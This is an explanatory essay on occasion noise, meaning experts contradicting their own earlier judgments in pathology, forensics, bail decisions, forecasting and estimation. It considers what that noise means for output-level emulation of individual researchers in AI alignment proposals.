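# Occasion noise in expert judgment as a tolerance band for emulating individuals

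## What occasion noise is, and what it means to emulate a person by their outputs

A fingerprint examiner compares the same two prints twice, some months apart, and reports a match the first time and "inconclusive" the second. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, an article about the psychologist's work on judgment, uses a case like this to explain what he means by noise. The examiner had only the prints to go on both times, and so had no good reason to change the answer. If the examiner had changed it because of hearing that the ballistics evidence suggested a different conclusion, Kahneman would call it bias.

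Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case on different occasions, with no new information. Researchers have found it in medicine, forensics, law, forecasting and reviewing, in very different amounts. It has more recently become relevant to AI safety, where some people want to build systems that answer as a particular expert would. They need to know how closely such a system can and should match the expert, which is harder to determine when the expert gives different answers to the same question.

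### Bias, noise and the parts of noise

*Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, the 2021 book by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, sets out the usual vocabulary. It treats a judgment as a measurement made by a human mind. Bias is the average of the errors and noise is their variability. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, also by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates the difference with teams at a shooting arcade. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, while a noisy team's shots are scattered. You can measure the scatter without knowing where the bull's-eye is, so you can study noise in questions where nobody knows the right answer, such as how promising a research idea is.

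Where a right answer does exist, the two kinds of error add up in a simple way. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an editorial that applies the book to radiation oncology, give the formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a panel rates proposals one point too high on average, and its ratings vary around that average with a standard deviation of two points. Its mean squared error is 1 + 4 = 5, and removing the bias would reduce it only to 4.

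The book then divides the noise in a system, a group of professionals whom an organisation treats as interchangeable, into parts. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these parts with two men who go to a cardiology clinic with the same chest pain. One goes home with a diagnosis of muscle strain, and the other gets a referral for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries.

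Level noise is the difference between professionals in their average judgment. One cardiologist may refer more patients overall than a colleague does. Stable pattern noise is a lasting difference in how one professional responds to certain cases. For example, a doctor who once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer now refers every farmer with chest pain. Occasion noise comes from passing circumstances, as when the same doctor is running late at the end of clinic and settles for a diagnosis of muscle strain. System noise squared is level noise squared plus pattern noise squared, and pattern noise squared is stable pattern noise squared plus occasion noise squared. The book tentatively suggests that occasion noise is often only a small share of system noise.

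The doctor who always refers farmers shows pattern noise, because his habit makes him disagree with his colleagues. He is still consistent, since he would refer the same farmer again next month. Dlugos and colleagues at one point mistakenly equate pattern noise with intra-rater reliability, which is how consistent one person is over time and is reduced only by occasion noise.

A hospital that wants every patient to get the same care has reason to reduce all three components. But a system meant to answer as this particular doctor would has to keep his general readiness to refer and his habit with farmers, since those are a large part of what makes the answers his. It is much less clear whether the system should also keep his hurried answers from the end of the day.

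### How to measure whether people agree with themselves

The basic instrument is the test-retest study, in which the same people judge the same cases on two or more occasions. It measures the within-person spread, which is how much one person's repeated answers to the same case differ, whatever the cause. The between-person spread is how much different people's answers to the same case differ.

Take a researcher who scores 50 research proposals from 0 to 10, and some months later scores the same 50 again. Each score has two parts:

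score = stable judgment + occasion noise

Her stable judgment of a proposal is the average score she would give it over many independent occasions. Her stable judgments of the 50 proposals have a standard deviation of 2, and her occasion noise has a standard deviation of 1. For simplicity, assume that the noise is independent between rounds, equally large for every proposal and unaffected by the ends of the scale.

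The retest correlation is the correlation between her first and second scores. The two rounds share only the stable part, so the correlation is the variance of the stable judgments divided by the total variance, or 2² / (2² + 1²) = 4/5 = 0.80. Subtracting her second score for a proposal from her first cancels the stable judgment and leaves only the noise from the two rounds. The two noises are independent, so their variances add to 1 + 1 = 2, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. If the noise follows a bell curve, about 8 of the 50 proposals will move by more than two points between rounds, even though she has learned nothing new about them.

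An investigator sees only the scores and has to estimate occasion noise from them, using the within-person standard deviation. This is the square root of half the average squared difference between the two scores for each proposal. Here the average squared difference is about 2, so her occasion noise is about 1 point on her own scale.

The correlation has no such units, and it depends heavily on which cases the investigator picks. If someone removes the obviously strong and weak proposals beforehand, so that her stable judgments of the rest have a standard deviation of only 1, her retest correlation falls to 1/2, although she is exactly as noisy as before. The correlation is also unaffected by uniform shifts, so for the full set of proposals it would still be 0.80 if she marked everything one point lower in the second round.

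Many professionals do not give scores at all. They answer "match" or "no match", "malignant" or "benign", and for answers like these the simplest measure is self-agreement, the share of cases on which a person gives the same answer both times. Its weakness is that some agreement comes by luck. Kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the agreement beyond chance a person achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

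Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the researcher recommends funding for the better half of the proposals in each round, she repeats her recommendation on about 79.5% of them, assuming the noise described above and bell curves throughout. Coin tosses would agree on 50%, so her kappa is 0.295/0.50, or 0.59. If she recommends only her top five, her self-agreement rises to roughly 91%, mostly because many proposals are never close to the top five. Chance agreement is then 82%, and kappa is about 0.51. On average, only about three of her first five choices make the second list.

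So the same researcher, with the same amount of noise, can accurately report a self-agreement of 80% or 91%. This makes percentages from different professions hard to compare unless we also know how often each answer comes up.

### Emulation by outputs

Output-level emulation means building a system intended to give the answers a particular person would give, without claiming to copy the processes in that person's brain. This is less demanding than running a scanned brain on a computer, which is what "emulation" usually brings to mind. It is less demanding even than "social role-fit emulation", a looser success criterion that Muehlhauser (2014) used in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* to frame his questions to Koene, a brain-emulation researcher. Muehlhauser took the criterion from an earlier report on the subject so that he could set aside questions of consciousness. A language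 model trained on the researcher's old reviews and notes would count as an attempt at output-level emulation, and the test would be whether it gives a fifty-first proposal the score she would have given it.

The argument for emulating researchers in particular is mainly about trust. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually intend, and it may need a great deal of research in a short time. AI systems could do much of that research, but people would then be relying on untrusted systems to work out how to make systems trustworthy. Imitation seems to avoid this circularity because, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states, an agent that imitates aligned human behaviour well enough should be aligned too. The paper describes imitation as unlikely to compete with other training methods in the long run, partly because expert data are expensive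 and partly because much of an expert's thinking is barely visible in their actions. Still, it suggests that imitators might serve as "research assistants" for the rest of the work.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) develop the idea for language models, which they treat as predictors of text. They think having a powerful predictor predict the outputs of other AI systems is highly unsafe, since those systems may themselves be unsafe. They propose predicting the most useful human outputs instead, and their main example is the results of people doing AI safety research. For instance, one could give the model an observation of a researcher starting a project and ask it for an observation from a year later.

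That proposal does not depend on who the human is, but a later essay, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, advocates aligning a system to one individual at a time. Its premise is that a person's own emulation, running faster, would still care about most of what the person cares about. Since the technology to scan a brain is lacking, the essay suggests training a system to predict the person's actions, with neural recordings to make the task easier, and then running it at perhaps a hundred times the person's speed on alignment research. A shorter companion piece, *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, describes the benefit as "justified trust in an effectively superhuman alignment researcher". Both pieces acknowledge that the hard part is getting the system to keep behaving like the person in situations unlike its training data.

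*Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* urges alignment researchers to save their document histories, keystrokes and meetings now, so that later models can learn how they work as well as what they publish. The post acknowledges that such models might level off at or below human ability, but adds that there could be any number of copies and they could work fast. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to six arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction. They argue that training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from humans, and that no human has ever taken control of humanity.

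AI research agents have since become good without imitating anyone in particular. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had found ways to reduce ten measurable alignment failures, and that their best methods beat ideas from experienced human researchers. When success can be measured like this, there seems little need to copy a person. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, points out that alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success. Deciding which of 50 proposals deserves a year of work is plausibly one of them, and it would be useful to apply a trusted researcher's judgment to many such decisions. However, the same paper holds that human judgment on these tasks is systematically flawed, and a faithful emulation would inherit the flaws.

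Proponents of imitation disagree about what to do with noise. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* says that imitators that outperform the people they learned from typically do so by acting faster and smoothing out human inconsistencies, which suggests that an imitator is better off without the noise. In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, an early forum proposal, one commenter worried that an imitator would waste effort modelling irrelevant quirks, including error tendencies that come from human physiology. But if the imitator is meant to be indistinguishable from the person, the target Cohen and Hutter describe, it has to keep some noise, because a system that always gave the same proposal the same score would soon be easy to tell apart from the researcher.

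### Two claims about the spread

People who hear that experts contradict themselves often draw two conclusions about emulating them, usually in one breath.

One claim is that nobody can match a person's answers better than the person does. The researcher's second-round scores correlate 0.80 with her first-round scores, and the differences between the two rounds have a standard deviation of 1.41 points. If the claim is true, no emulation could come closer to her first-round scores than that. The prediction ceiling is the best match to a person's single answers that any predictor could reach, given that person's within-person spread. The claim puts this ceiling exactly at the person's match with themselves. This is a statistical claim, so whether it is true of the researcher and her 50 proposals doesn't depend on what the emulation is for.

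The other is that an emulation within that spread is faithful enough. The range of differences between emulation and original that people accept as faithful is the tolerance band. A natural way to set it is individual equivalence, the standard that a substitute should differ from the original by little more than the original differs from itself. This has a precedent in the Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap for brain emulation, which allows an emulation to depart from the original because of noise or chaos, so long as it stays within what one would expect of the original under the same disturbances. Calculations from the scores can't show that this standard is right, because that depends on what the emulation is for.

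Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. A system might be able to match the researcher more closely than she matches herself, even if nobody needs it to, or 1.41 points might be the limit but still too loose a tolerance for the job.

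## How often pathologists and fingerprint examiners contradict themselves

To judge either claim about emulation, we need to know how large the within-person spread is in real experts. Some of the best measurements come from pathologists and fingerprint examiners, because their cases are slides and images that an investigator can show them again months later. They also see so many similar cases at work that they are unlikely to recognise one from an old test.

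### Biopsies read twice

Joann Elmore once had a skin biopsy that received three different interpretations, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. The experience led her to study how often this happens. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (2017), Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues recruited pathologists from ten US states to read biopsies of growths in the skin's pigment cells, from which melanoma develops. Each pathologist read 48 of the 240 biopsies, with one slide per biopsy and a note of the patient's age and the biopsy's location on the body. At least eight months later, 118 pathologists read the same slides again, though some read only 36. The slides came in a new random order, and nobody told the pathologists that they were repeats.

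The pathologists could choose from 56 diagnostic terms, and a single biopsy attracted ten different terms on average. To make the answers comparable, the investigators sorted the terms into five classes according to the treatment each one calls for:

- Class I: ordinary or mildly abnormal moles, which need no further treatment.
- Class II: moderately abnormal moles, where a surgeon might remove a little more skin.
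- Class III: severely abnormal moles and melanoma in situ, which has not yet grown into the deeper skin.
- Class IV: thin invasive melanomas, where the surgeon removes at least another centimetre all round.
- Class V: thicker invasive melanomas, which may also need lymph node tests or drugs.

Overall, the pathologists put 67% of the biopsies in the same class both times, and their kappa averaged 0.57. The rate depended heavily on the first diagnosis. Pathologists who first chose class V chose it again 83% of the time, but those who first chose class II, a moderately abnormal mole, chose it again only 35% of the time.

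By the paper's counts, 70% of the changed readings moved by only one class. But in 196 of the 5,112 pairs of readings (about 4%), the same pathologist put the same biopsy in class I or II on one occasion and called it invasive melanoma on the other. For a patient, that could be the difference between little or no treatment and major skin surgery.

Class II is troublesome partly because it lies between other classes, so a second reading can move a case up or down the scale, while cases in classes I and V can move in only one direction. The investigators also deliberately chose difficult cases. Class I made up 10% of their biopsies, compared with 83% of such biopsies in a large health plan in the Pacific Northwest, so a pathologist's self-agreement over an ordinary week is probably well above 67%. The pathologists also couldn't look at more slides, order further tests or ask a colleague, as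 they sometimes can at work.

Switching from a microscope to digital scans seems to add little to pathologists' inconsistency. In *Accuracy of Digital Pathologic Analysis vs Traditional Microscopy*, Onega, Barnhill and colleagues studied 87 pathologists who had all read their first slides under a microscope. For the second reading, the investigators randomly assigned 46 of them to the microscope again and 41 to digital scans of the same slides. Self-agreement was 66.4% with the microscope and 62.7% with the scans, a difference small enough to be chance. The participants and slides overlap with those of Elmore and colleagues, so this is not an independent replication.

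Pathologists reading breast biopsies also contradict themselves more often on borderline cases than on clear ones. In a study published in 2017, 49 pathologists from eight US states each read the same 60 slides twice, at least nine months apart. They agreed with their own first diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, and 84% of the time for both benign tissue with no abnormal cells and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. For atypia, where the cells look abnormal but do not amount to cancer, they agreed only 53% of the time.

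The choice of cases affects the overall average here too. The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer specialists, reports that the full set of 240 slides had 72 cases of atypia and 23 of invasive cancer. The investigators included extra cases of atypia to measure agreement on it more precisely. If the proportions had been reversed, the same pathologists would have looked much more consistent.

### Fingerprints compared twice

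A fingerprint examiner compares a crime-scene print, which is often smudged or partial, with a clean print from a known person. The examiner first decides whether the crime-scene print is good enough to use. If it is, the examiner reaches one of three conclusions: identification (both prints come from the same finger), exclusion (they do not), or inconclusive.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners about seven months after an earlier study. Each examiner judged 25 pairs of prints from that study a second time without knowing it. To make the test hard, the investigators searched an FBI database of prints from more than 58 million people for convincing lookalikes to use in the non-matching pairs. They also withheld background information that might bias an examiner.

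The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became inconclusive, and no examiner replaced a correct exclusion with a false identification. The changes to correct identifications were more worrying, since 20 of the 265 became inconclusive and 9 became wrong exclusions.

As with the biopsies, the middle category was the least stable. Some examiners use this category for crime-scene prints that are good enough to exclude a person but not to identify one. Examiners repeated 93% of their decisions that a print was good enough for identification, 85% of their decisions that a print was useless, and only 55% of their decisions that a print belonged in the middle category.

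The examiners also rated how difficult each comparison was. They repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated easy or moderately difficult, but only 69% of those they had rated difficult or very difficult. So an examiner often has some idea of which conclusions they might not reach again.

The changes were also concentrated on particular prints. The retest included 389 randomly chosen pairs from the same finger. For 257 of these pairs, all the examiners in the first round had agreed on whether to make an identification, and in the retest someone changed that decision on only 2 of them. Someone changed the decision on 44 of the other 132 pairs, even though each pair went back to only about two examiners on average. So for an examiner who repeats 90% of decisions, the chance of a reversal is close to zero on most pairs and substantial on a few, rather than one in ten on every pair. *How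 experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* uses repeated readings of mammograms and spine images to investigate why ambiguous cases produce reversals.

Mistakes were much less stable than correct answers. Ulery and colleagues deliberately retested examiners on their own errors a few months later. Examiners repeated 68 of 226 wrong exclusions (30%) and none of four wrong identifications. The researchers estimated that a different examiner would have made the same wrong exclusion 19% of the time. The higher rate for the same examiner suggests that part of an examiner's tendency to err is lasting, and some examiners did make far more wrong exclusions than others.

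Footwear examiners, who match shoeprints to shoes, show the same instability in their errors. *Accuracy, Reproducibility, and Repeatability of Forensic Footwear Examiner Decisions* (Hicklin, Parks and Richetelli, 2022) reports 6,610 comparisons by 84 examiners. Different examiners reproduced 19.9% of the wrong exclusions, but examiners repeated only one of their own wrong exclusions and none of their own wrong identifications.

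An emulation built from an expert's past decisions will be based on a record containing many errors that the expert would not make again. Nothing in the record identifies those errors.

### Agreeing with yourself and agreeing with a colleague

Three of these studies also measured how often different people agreed about the same cases. The table gives both rates.

| Judgment | Same person twice | Two different people |
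|---|---|---|
| Breast biopsy: invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Breast biopsy: ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 79% |
| Breast biopsy: atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Breast biopsy: benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |
| Skin biopsy: class I | 77% | 71% |
| Skin biopsy: class II | 35% | 25% |
| Skin biopsy: class III | 60% | 45% |
| Skin biopsy: class IV | 63% | 46% |
| Skin biopsy: class V | 83% | 77% |
| Fingerprint identification: easy or medium | 92% | 85% |
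| Fingerprint identification: difficult | 69% | 55% |
| Fingerprint exclusion: easy or medium | 88% | 77% |
| Fingerprint exclusion: difficult | 70% | 50% |

People agreed with themselves more often than with each other in every row, by 3 to 20 percentage points. If two pathologists had no lasting differences, one would be as likely as the other to give any particular diagnosis for a given slide. A second reading by a colleague would then match the first as often as a second reading by the same pathologist. The gap therefore reflects lasting differences between people, plus any help they got from remembering their first answers.

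Pathologists disagreed with themselves on atypia 47% of the time and with each other 57% of the time, so most of the disagreement between colleagues would remain even if they all had the same standards. Ulery and colleagues found something similar for non-matching fingerprints, where examiners disagreed with themselves about 70% as often as with each other.

This makes it hard to test whether an emulation has captured a particular person. If a pathologist's colleagues match her reading of atypia 43% of the time, and she matches it 53% of the time when she rereads the slide, her readings of atypia would barely distinguish a system that had learned a great deal about her judgment from one that had learned only the profession's.

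But experts can also disagree with each other while staying consistent themselves. After doctors remove a blood clot from a stroke patient's brain, a CT scan may show bright patches, which can be fresh bleeding or dye left over from the procedure. *Is This Contrast?* reports how 18 specialists read 30 such scans. They agreed only moderately on whether there was blood, with a kappa of 0.40, and were unanimous on just 5 scans. Yet the median specialist had a kappa of 0.86 with their own earlier readings, and three specialists repeated theirs exactly.

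These specialists seem to have had consistent but different ways of reading the scans. A colleague would be a poor substitute for any one of them, and an emulation would have something individual to learn. To know whether experts differ in this way, we need both the within-person and the between-person spread for the same cases.

How often surgeons change their own opinions on whether to operate, and how often they agree with each other, varies widely from case to case. Dlugos and colleagues describe an older survey in which surgeons gave their opinions on 19 test cases on two occasions. Fewer than 10% of responses changed on two cases, 20% to 29% changed on eight, and more than 40% changed on another. Agreement among the surgeons ranged from over 90% on five cases to between 50% and 59% on two.

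### Other questions, other intervals

Pathologists' consistency can depend as much on the question they are asked as on the difficulty of the case. A study published in September 2026, *Leveraging digital pathology to enhance breast cancer diagnosis in low-resource settings*, had two pathologists in Uganda examine 100 breast specimens twice, two weeks apart, once on glass slides and once on digital scans. The kappas between each pathologist's two readings were 0.91 and 0.86 for the basic diagnosis, but only 0.40 and 0.20 for the grade of the cancer, which describes how abnormal it looks. The change of format may account for some of the difference between readings.

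Training and a clear numerical cutoff may help pathologists agree with themselves. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, from June 2026, describes a worldwide course for 751 pathologists. PD-L1 is a protein on tumour cells, and the share of cells that carry it helps doctors decide whether to give a patient immunotherapy. The pathologists scored 15 samples on one day and again on the next, giving 4,441 pairs of readings. Their two readings agreed 95.9% of the time on whether a sample passed a 1% cutoff, and 91.4% for a 50% cutoff.

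The difference between the two cutoffs is smaller than it looks, with kappas of 0.87 and 0.83, because most samples were above 1% and chance agreement was therefore higher at that cutoff. Both kappas are well above the 0.57 for skin biopsies, but a pathologist who scored 15 samples yesterday may remember the answers. The course had also just taught everyone the same rules, and the pathologists may follow them less closely later.

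It is hard to say how much the time between judgments matters in general, but the fingerprint study provides some evidence. Examiners sometimes saw the same crime-scene print twice during the first test, usually about a week apart. They repeated 92.2% of their decisions on whether the print was good enough for identification, compared with 89.7% after seven months. Most of the inconsistency was therefore present within days. We would expect this if passing circumstances and close calls cause most changes, since a gradual change in the examiners' standards would take longer to show up.

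In *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, Ma, Semsarian and colleagues (2023) looked for studies that had pathologists classify the same slides at different points in time, to see whether their definition of DCIS had gradually widened. They found none. A researcher's archive might cover ten or twenty years, so the lack of evidence about slow changes is a gap for anyone hoping to emulate someone from old documents.

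*Interobserver variability in interpretation of coronary arteriograms* (Kemp, 1980) describes a pilot study in which three medical centres each read 30 angiogram films twice. Each reading was a consensus of the centre's staff, so the results apply to groups, not individual doctors. A centre's two readings gave the same number of seriously narrowed vessels in 68% of cases, and different centres agreed in 61%.

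The centres' two estimates of how narrow a vessel was had correlations of 0.78 to 0.94 for the first stretch of one major artery, but 0.59 to 0.85 for another. Readings of the smaller branches varied so much that Kemp considered the same analysis meaningless. Group discussion evidently does not remove this variation, at least when the image is hard to read.

Doctors also differ in how often they contradict themselves. In an earlier study of American veterans' angiograms, 22 physicians read 13 films on two occasions, and some were far more consistent than others across everything they had to report. The more consistent physicians also tended to agree more with their colleagues and to have more experience reading angiograms. An average for the profession would overstate the spread of the consistent physicians and understate that of the others, so a tolerance band for emulating one physician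 would need repeat readings from that person, on the kinds of case the emulation will handle.

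## How often judges, forecasters and reviewers contradict themselves

Most professional judgments are harder to repeat than readings of slides or fingerprints, which are easy to show someone twice. Ashton (2000) reviewed the research on whether professionals give the same answer when they see the same case again, including only studies in which working professionals did tasks reasonably close to their everyday work. Most of the research came from medicine and psychology, weather forecasting, human resources, and business. The studies varied widely in design and quality, and Ashton concluded that knowledge of the subject was "quite meager".

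Ashton distinguished studies in which investigators hid repeated cases in a single session from those in which they brought the same people back days or months later. Average reliability differed between the two methods and between fields.

Collecting both answers in a single session misses some occasion noise, because the person has had the same night's sleep and is probably in much the same mood for both. The first answer is also easier to remember. Both effects should make people look more consistent than they would be across months, although tiredness late in a long session could make them look less consistent.

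Ashton's four areas don't include courts or peer review. *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (2022) opens with a longer list of fields where researchers have found experts contradicting themselves. That list adds forensics and agriculture but also omits courts and peer review.

### Magistrates and bail

When an English court adjourns a criminal case, magistrates must decide whether to grant the defendant bail, grant it with conditions such as a curfew, or keep the defendant in custody. Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, tested how consistently they decide. In the study, 81 magistrates from 44 courts each completed a booklet of 41 invented cases. Each case gave the same nine kinds of fact, including the seriousness of the charge, the defendant's record and the strength of the prosecution's case. The last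 seven cases were copies of earlier ones with only the defendant's name changed.

The magistrates' average kappa was 0.69, compared with 0.57 for the pathologists who read skin biopsies twice. But the pathologists waited at least eight months between readings, while the magistrates saw both versions of a case in the same booklet.

Twenty-nine of the 81 magistrates (36%) were perfectly consistent. The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic* reported that only a third were consistent, which is roughly right but sounds worse than it is. If every decision was equally likely to change, a magistrate who repeats 86% of decisions would have only about a 35% chance of repeating all seven, so self-agreement of about 86% would be enough to produce Dhami's result.

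The kappas for individual magistrates are much less informative than the average, because each depends on only seven pairs of decisions. Twelve magistrates had a kappa below 0.40, and some had a kappa of 0, but a magistrate can get a kappa of 0 by changing only one decision. If she chose conditional bail for all seven cases the first time and for six of them the second time, her actual agreement and the agreement expected by chance would both be six out of seven, so her kappa would be 0. Measuring how noisy one particular magistrate is would take far more repeats.

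After each decision, the magistrates rated how certain they were that it was appropriate, from 0 to 10. Their average rating was 8.3, and the more confident magistrates were no more consistent than the others (the correlation was 0.00). The fingerprint examiners did change their minds more often on comparisons they had rated difficult. The two findings are compatible, because people may have a good idea of which of their own decisions they might reverse, even if the most confident person in a group is not the most consistent.

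Dhami's results offer little support for the explanation she gave The Independent, that lay magistrates find it hard to develop consistency because they sit for only 35 half-days a year. Magistrates with more years on the bench were not significantly more consistent. The nine full-time professional magistrates in the study had an average kappa of 0.74, against 0.68 for the 70 lay magistrates, but with so few professionals, that gap could easily be due to chance.

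The magistrates differed widely from each other. Given the same 27 cases, one magistrate granted unconditional bail twice and another 23 times. Dhami also tried to describe each magistrate's decisions with a simple rule that checks the facts one at a time and predicts a harsher decision as soon as a fact favours one. For three-quarters of the magistrates, the best-fitting version of the rule checked only one fact, and that fact varied between magistrates. So an emulation of one magistrate would have individual patterns to learn, as with the specialists who read brain scans.

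It is hard to know how well these figures apply to a real courtroom. Dhami saw courts where magistrates often faced more than 30 cases in a morning, and in one session they averaged a little over three minutes per case. That pressure might make them less consistent than they were with a booklet. However, lay magistrates usually decide real cases in small groups, which might even out some of each person's variation.

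### What court records can show

Researchers have searched court records of thousands of real decisions for signs that irrelevant circumstances affect judges. Some have linked rulings to the weather, the time since the judge last ate, or local sports results. But these records never show one judge deciding the same case twice.

Earlier research by criminologists had found that some courts refused bail more often than others, and that differences in the cases did not fully explain this. Dhami points out that the cases they compared were only similar, so the magistrates might have been responding to real differences that the criminologists had not taken into account.

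The best-known study of court records has a related weakness. In 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli judges ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners seeking parole at the start of a session, and almost none just before a food break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of the cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come at the end of a session, and they were less likely to get parole anyway. The judges' approval rate could therefore have fallen even if hunger had no effect on them.

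Comparing decisions by weather avoids this problem, since nobody schedules hearings around it. But the records still give only a minimum for how often a judge would change a decision. Suppose a judge grants 60% of requests on cool days and 55% on hot days, and the cases are equally strong on average. If she could hear the same 100 cases in both kinds of weather, at least five decisions would have to change. Many more might, because heat could make her harsher in some cases and more lenient in others, and she may also change her mind for reasons unrelated to the weather. A judge could therefore be very inconsistent even if the records show only a small effect.

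### Forecasting the weather and other events

The same difficulty arises with weather forecasters, because no two storms are alike. Hammond and Lusk (1991), in *Effects of Stress on Judgment and Decision Making In Dynamic Tasks*, describe a study of meteorologists predicting thunderstorms near Denver's airport. The forecasts were more accurate on high-stress days, when there was a lot of storm activity, than on quiet days. But the weather differed too, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the forecasters.

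Across their studies, which also covered hail and microbursts (sudden downdraughts that can endanger aircraft), Hammond and Lusk found only moderate agreement "within and between expert judges". The microburst forecasters agreed modestly with each other about the chance of a microburst when the investigators gave them exact values for the warning signs. They agreed even less when they had to judge the signs themselves from displays of a developing storm, as they would at work, and they hardly agreed at all about the sign they considered most important.

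Much of the variation therefore arises while experts are interpreting the data. A test that gives people a tidy summary of each case, as Dhami's booklet did, leaves out that step and may underestimate how much their answers would vary at work.

Some published "consistency" figures are not based on repeated cases. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) combines 31 studies that use the lens model, a method for comparing how a person uses the facts of a case with how those facts relate to the real outcome. Consistency here means how closely a weighted sum of the facts can reproduce the person's judgments.

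Occasion noise lowers that figure, but so does any stable habit that a weighted sum cannot capture. For example, a magistrate who refuses bail only when the charge is serious and the defendant also has weak ties to the community could repeat every decision and still get an imperfect score for consistency. The distinction may matter less for the hail forecasters in Hammond and Lusk's report, because a weighted sum matched their forecasts closely.

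Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, measure consistency in another way. They asked undergraduates, ordinary forecasters and "superforecasters" (the top 2% of participants in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community) to put numbers on phrases such as "likely" and "doubtful" in statements about world events. They counted people as more consistent if their numbers depended less on which event the phrase described, and if they allowed a narrower range of meanings for each phrase. The superforecasters did at least as well as the other two groups. The test measures how steadily people use words, and gives little evidence about whether they would make the same forecast twice.

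To measure how often forecasters contradict themselves, an investigator needs a case where the information stays fixed, such as a written description of a patient. When a tournament question is asked again some months later, the news has changed, and a forecaster may have good reason to give a different probability.

Mellers and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. The two estimates of a repeated case were within 10 percentage points of each other 62% of the time, 11 to 20 points apart 25% of the time, and more than 20 points apart 13% of the time.

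Experts in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* look more consistent, but they answered on a coarser scale. They estimated the chance that patients who died after doctors limited or withdrew life support would otherwise have recovered. In 34 repeat assessments, the median change was zero levels, although at least a quarter of the answers moved by one level or more. One level covered probabilities above 25% and up to 50%, so an expert whose estimate rose from 30% to 45% would have given the same answer both times. The general practitioners' scale would have recorded a change of 15 points.

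### Estimating how long a task will take

Estimates of software work are easier to repeat than forecasts about world events. *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort* (Grimstad and Jørgensen, 2007) reports an experiment in which seven experienced software professionals each estimated the hours they would need for 60 changes to a web-based database system. They worked in three half-day sessions, about a month apart, and six of the changes appeared in two different sessions.

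Grimstad and Jørgensen measured each difference as a percentage of the smaller estimate, so estimates of 10 and then 15 hours differed by 50%. The median difference was 50% and the mean was 71%. Of the 42 pairs of estimates, seven were identical, but in 15 the larger estimate was at least twice the smaller. All seven professionals doubled or halved an estimate at least once.

The table shows the estimates, in hours, from the two professionals with the largest and smallest average differences.

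| Task | Largest average difference: first estimate | Second estimate | Smallest average difference: first estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 25 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 80 | 30 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 112 | 72 | 30 | 28 |

Such errors only partly cancelled out over the whole project. Adding up the six tasks reduced the median difference across all seven professionals from 50% to 36%. The second person's total barely moved, but the first person's fell by 40 hours, mainly because of one large task.

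The correlation between first and second estimates was 0.7, but it was probably that high only because the tasks varied so much, from about an hour to a couple of weeks of work.

Repeated estimates by the same professional still differed less than estimates by different professionals. The median difference between two people's first estimates for the same task was about 90%. For the fifth task, first estimates ranged from 6 to 80 hours.

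More consistent estimates are not necessarily better. As Grimstad and Jørgensen point out, someone who answers "10 hours" to every question is perfectly consistent but unhelpful. They compared the professionals' consistency with their accuracy in an earlier experiment, in which the professionals had estimated and then completed tasks. The results were unclear, because the correlation between inconsistency and error was -0.3 but became 0.4 after one person was removed.

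Inconsistency limits how accurate an estimator can be. Suppose a task takes 12.5 hours and someone estimates 10 hours on one day and 15 on another. Each estimate is wrong by 20%, even though their average is exactly right. Grimstad and Jørgensen estimate that inconsistency of the size they found would by itself cause a typical error of about 20%.

Seven people is a small sample, but the experiment probably does not exaggerate the problem by much. The written descriptions were clearer than usual and had little irrelevant detail, which should have made consistency easier. Small tasks do not explain the result either, because the average difference was larger (93%) when both estimates were above eight hours. The figure may not hold for other kinds of prediction. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite earlier work in which weather forecasters were, on average, far more consistent than stockbrokers.

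### Reviewers and researchers

One reviewer's repeated scores for the same paper, grant application or abstract would be the most useful repeat evidence for emulating a researcher, but good evidence of this kind is the scarcest.

Conference experiments usually compare different reviewers instead. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent some submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them. This measures between-person spread and cannot show how much of the disagreement came from occasion noise.

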